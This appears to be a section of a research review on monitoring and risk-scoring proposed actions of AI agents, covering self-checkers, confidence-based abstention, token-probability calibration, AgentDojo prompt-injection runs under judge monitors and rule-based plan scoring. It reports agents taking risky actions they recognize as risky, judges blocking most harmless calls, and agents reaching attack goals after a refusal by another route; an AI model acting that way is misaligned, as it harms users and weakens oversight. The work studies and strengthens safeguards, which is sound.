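A model can recognize a risk and still take the risky action, so one remedy is to have the same model check each action before it runs. Tang and colleagues built such a checker and gave it short descriptions like those in the knowledge test. Across eight models, the checker raised the average pass rate on the execution test from 14% to 69%, while a prompt with safety guidelines raised it to 45%. The paper's headline figure, a 55.3% reduction in risky actions, is a difference in percentage points. The share of failed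 runs fell from 86% to 31%, a relative reduction of 64%. These cases can't show how many harmless actions the checker would reject.

### Stated confidence and the decision to act

What a model should do depends on how bad a mistake would be, as well as on the yes-or-no answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this in a test called RiskEval, where a model may answer a quiz question or abstain. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses between 0.1 and 100 points, an amount given in the prompt. By the rule above, the model should answer when it is at least 9% confident at the lowest penalty, and at least 99% confident at the highest.

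When the penalty changed, the models' stated confidence changed little, and they kept answering almost everything, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer. Only the second result is a failure, although the paper treats both as failures. A penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right, so the stated confidence should stay the same.

Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' choices and applied the threshold rule to their stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, this improved the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.688 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.517 to −0.169. But all ten models still lost points on average, so each would have done better by never answering. Their stated confidence was far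 too high on this exam, with an ECE between 0.47 and 0.85.

Confidence does affect some models' choices. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* used a pattern of internal activity that distinguished questions Gemma 3 27B was confident about from those it wasn't. Adding the pattern made Gemma abstain less often on multiple-choice questions, and subtracting it made Gemma abstain more often. Several models also changed how often they abstained when the prompt gave a different confidence threshold. RiskEval instead gives a penalty, from which the model has to calculate the threshold, and models may fail at that step. Software that receives a risk score can calculate the threshold reliably if the developer has set a penalty for the mistake.

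Both of these studies graded answers against a key. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) used recorded market prices. It asked twelve models 40 questions about whether a stock would close higher ten trading days later, which is close to a coin flip. Each model could answer with a probability, search the web, or decline because nobody could know. The models answered 6.5% of the time without market data and 54.0% of the time with a panel of technical indicators. But the average distance of their stated probabilities from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points.

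The rate of answering therefore changed by 48 points, and the stated probability by 3. This contrast looks worse than it is, because the rate counts an answer of 53% the same as one of 90%. If only answers at least 15 points from 50% count, the rate with the full panel is 7.5%. Most answers were still close to 50%. They were also poor forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.281, which is worse than the 0.250 from always saying 50%.

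The panel's effect did not depend on whether its contents were true. In a related experiment, the models answered 37.6% of the time with a real panel and 36.8% with one whose numbers Aggarwal took entirely from other dates. Telling the models to decide first whether the outcome could be known at all did help, cutting the answer rate on the original questions from 54.0% to 10.2%. A thoroughness instruction of the same length cut it only to 47.6%. Like the checker that Tang and colleagues built, the instruction to decide first separates the judgment from the decision to act. But answering a client's question badly is much less serious than deleting a folder, and the models differed widely around the average, with some always answering and others never doing so.

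### Token probabilities of the action itself

An agent writes a tool call as text, so the call's probability is the product of its token probabilities. This probability measures how strongly the model favored the call over alternatives. It is a kind of verdict confidence rather than a risk score, because a harmful call can have a high probability.

In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) tested the probability that a model assigns to its tool call on requests involving 50 different tools. They left out tokens that only format the call. They compared this probability with MICE, which also uses the model's intermediate layers. MICE converts the internal state at each layer into text, which is nonsense in the early layers and closer to the final call in later ones. A small classifier then estimates the chance that the call is correct from its raw probability and its similarity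 to each layer's text. The researchers expected a call that takes shape gradually over the layers to be more reliable than one that appears only in the last few.

They measured the benefit with the points system above, running a call only if its estimated chance of being correct exceeded the threshold. Never running a call scores 0. Each cell in the table lists the results for the raw probability, a recalibrated version of it, and the better-performing version of MICE, in that order. The calibration error is a smoothed form of the ECE.

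| Model | Calibration error | Points if a wrong call costs 1 | Points if a wrong call costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.184 / 0.039 / 0.040 | 0.015 / 0.027 / 0.100 | −0.323 / 0.000 / 0.024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.229 / 0.032 / 0.032 | −0.129 / 0.000 / 0.072 | −0.579 / 0.000 / 0.023 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.312 / 0.027 / 0.041 | −0.209 / 0.000 / 0.071 | −1.528 / 0.000 / 0.013 |

When mistakes are heavily penalized, relying on the raw probability is worse than having no agent. Recalibration prevents these losses, but at a penalty of 9 it is no better than having no agent, most likely because no call exceeds the threshold of 0.9. MICE is no better calibrated than the recalibrated probability, but it scores higher because it can identify some calls that are safe to run.

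The gains are still small. Llama 3 8B's results with a very small penalty for wrong calls imply that about 42% of its calls were correct. Knowing exactly which calls were correct would therefore earn about 0.42 points per request, compared with 0.100 and 0.024 for MICE. The evaluation also counted a call as correct only if it exactly matched a reference call that GPT-3.5 had produced for an invented request, and a correct call can still do harm if the request was harmful.

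*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) comes closer to testing scores against real outcomes. Its agents worked on shell commands, database queries and Python functions, and a program checked whether each task had succeeded. A recalibrated token-probability score for the whole run had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.70 across three models and three kinds of task. In one case its ECE was only 0.002, but its AUROC was 0.52 and its Brier score was the same as if it had always predicted the success rate. A classifier that used the model's internal state at each action did better, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84, but like MICE it requires access to the model's internals. The outcomes come from code that actually ran, but they measure task failure, which is often harmless.

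### From single steps to whole runs

A monitor scores one step at a time, while the owner of the system cares whether the whole run ends badly. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that calibrated scores for the steps don't by themselves give a calibrated score for the run. Suppose every run has 50 steps and a judge gives each step a 1% risk of harm. These scores are calibrated if 1% of steps cause harm, but the share of harmful runs depends on how those steps are distributed. If the harms are independent, about 40% of runs contain at least one. If the harmful steps fill entire runs, only 1% of runs contain any.

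The same study recorded the stated confidence of four models on runs of up to 50 steps. This confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs. A developer should therefore check calibration separately for early and late steps.

Blocking a step can also change what the agent does next. Ray ran a Qwen2.5 7B agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes without a monitor, then repeated them twice, each time with a different judge scoring every proposed tool call. The outcomes are simulated, but they record whether an attack reached its goal.

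| Monitor | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |

The smaller judge stopped most of the attacks because it blocked most of the agent's actions. On the office tasks, where no attack had succeeded even without a monitor, it blocked 85% of the tool calls and cut the share of completed tasks from 26% to 16%. The larger judge's reduction in attacks was not statistically significant. The judges used different thresholds, so these results don't show which one ranks actions better.

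In a further 389 paired episodes, the larger judge prevented 29 attacks that succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only with the judge in place. The smaller judge prevented 34 attacks, and 5 others succeeded only with it in place. After a judge refuses an action, the agent tries something else, which may be worse. Measuring this effect requires testing the monitor with blocking switched on, because logs of unmonitored runs don't show how the agent responds to a refusal.

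### A risk score from features of the plan

A monitor can also rate an action without using a token-probability or verbalized score from a language model. In *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026), the agent submits a structured plan that lists each step's tool, arguments and permissions, and whether the step can be undone. Fixed rules do most of the detection. A logistic regression then computes a risk score from nine features, including the plan's length and whether any step is irreversible, deletes data or touches sensitive data. If a plan breaks exactly one critical rule, the score determines whether the software blocks it or asks the user to confirm.

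After Platt scaling, the score's ECE was 0.013, lower than that of most of the language-model scores above. But the plans and their labels came from nine templates that Hossain and colleagues had written, so the regression mostly had to recover each template's label. The published sizes of the training, validation and test sets add up to 63 more than the 428 plans in the dataset, so some plans must have been used twice.

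On AgentHarm, an outside benchmark split evenly between harmful and harmless tasks that often use the same tools, *NEXUS* had an F1 score of 0.591. Flagging every task as harmful would have scored 0.667. Features of a plan can capture irreversibility consistently and with little compute, but they can't capture the purpose of a request, which a language model can at least infer from the text.

### Both scores on the same actions

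No published study seems to have scored the same proposed actions by both token probability and verbalized rating, then checked both scores against what the actions did. One obstacle is that a blocked action has no outcome, so if the software blocks every action with a high score, the record lacks the cases that matter most. Researchers can avoid this by running every action in a sandbox, as Ray did in the episodes without a monitor.

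Harm is also hard to assign to a single step. Ray logged each proposed call with its score, but AgentDojo records only whether the attack succeeded by the end of the episode. Labeling every call in a successful attack as harmful would mislabel the harmless search for an address that came before the leak. Ray therefore chose not to compute an AUROC from those logs.

Researchers could get around this with a sandbox that can return to a saved state. They could run the same episode from just before a proposed action, several times with the action and several times without it, and define the action's risk as the difference in how often damage follows. They could then test both scores against that risk. This would take many runs because harmful actions are rare. If one action in a hundred does damage, collecting 100 harmful ones takes about 10,000 proposed actions, each with its own set of repeated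 runs. A sandbox would also miss slow harms, such as a deleted backup that nobody needs until the following year.
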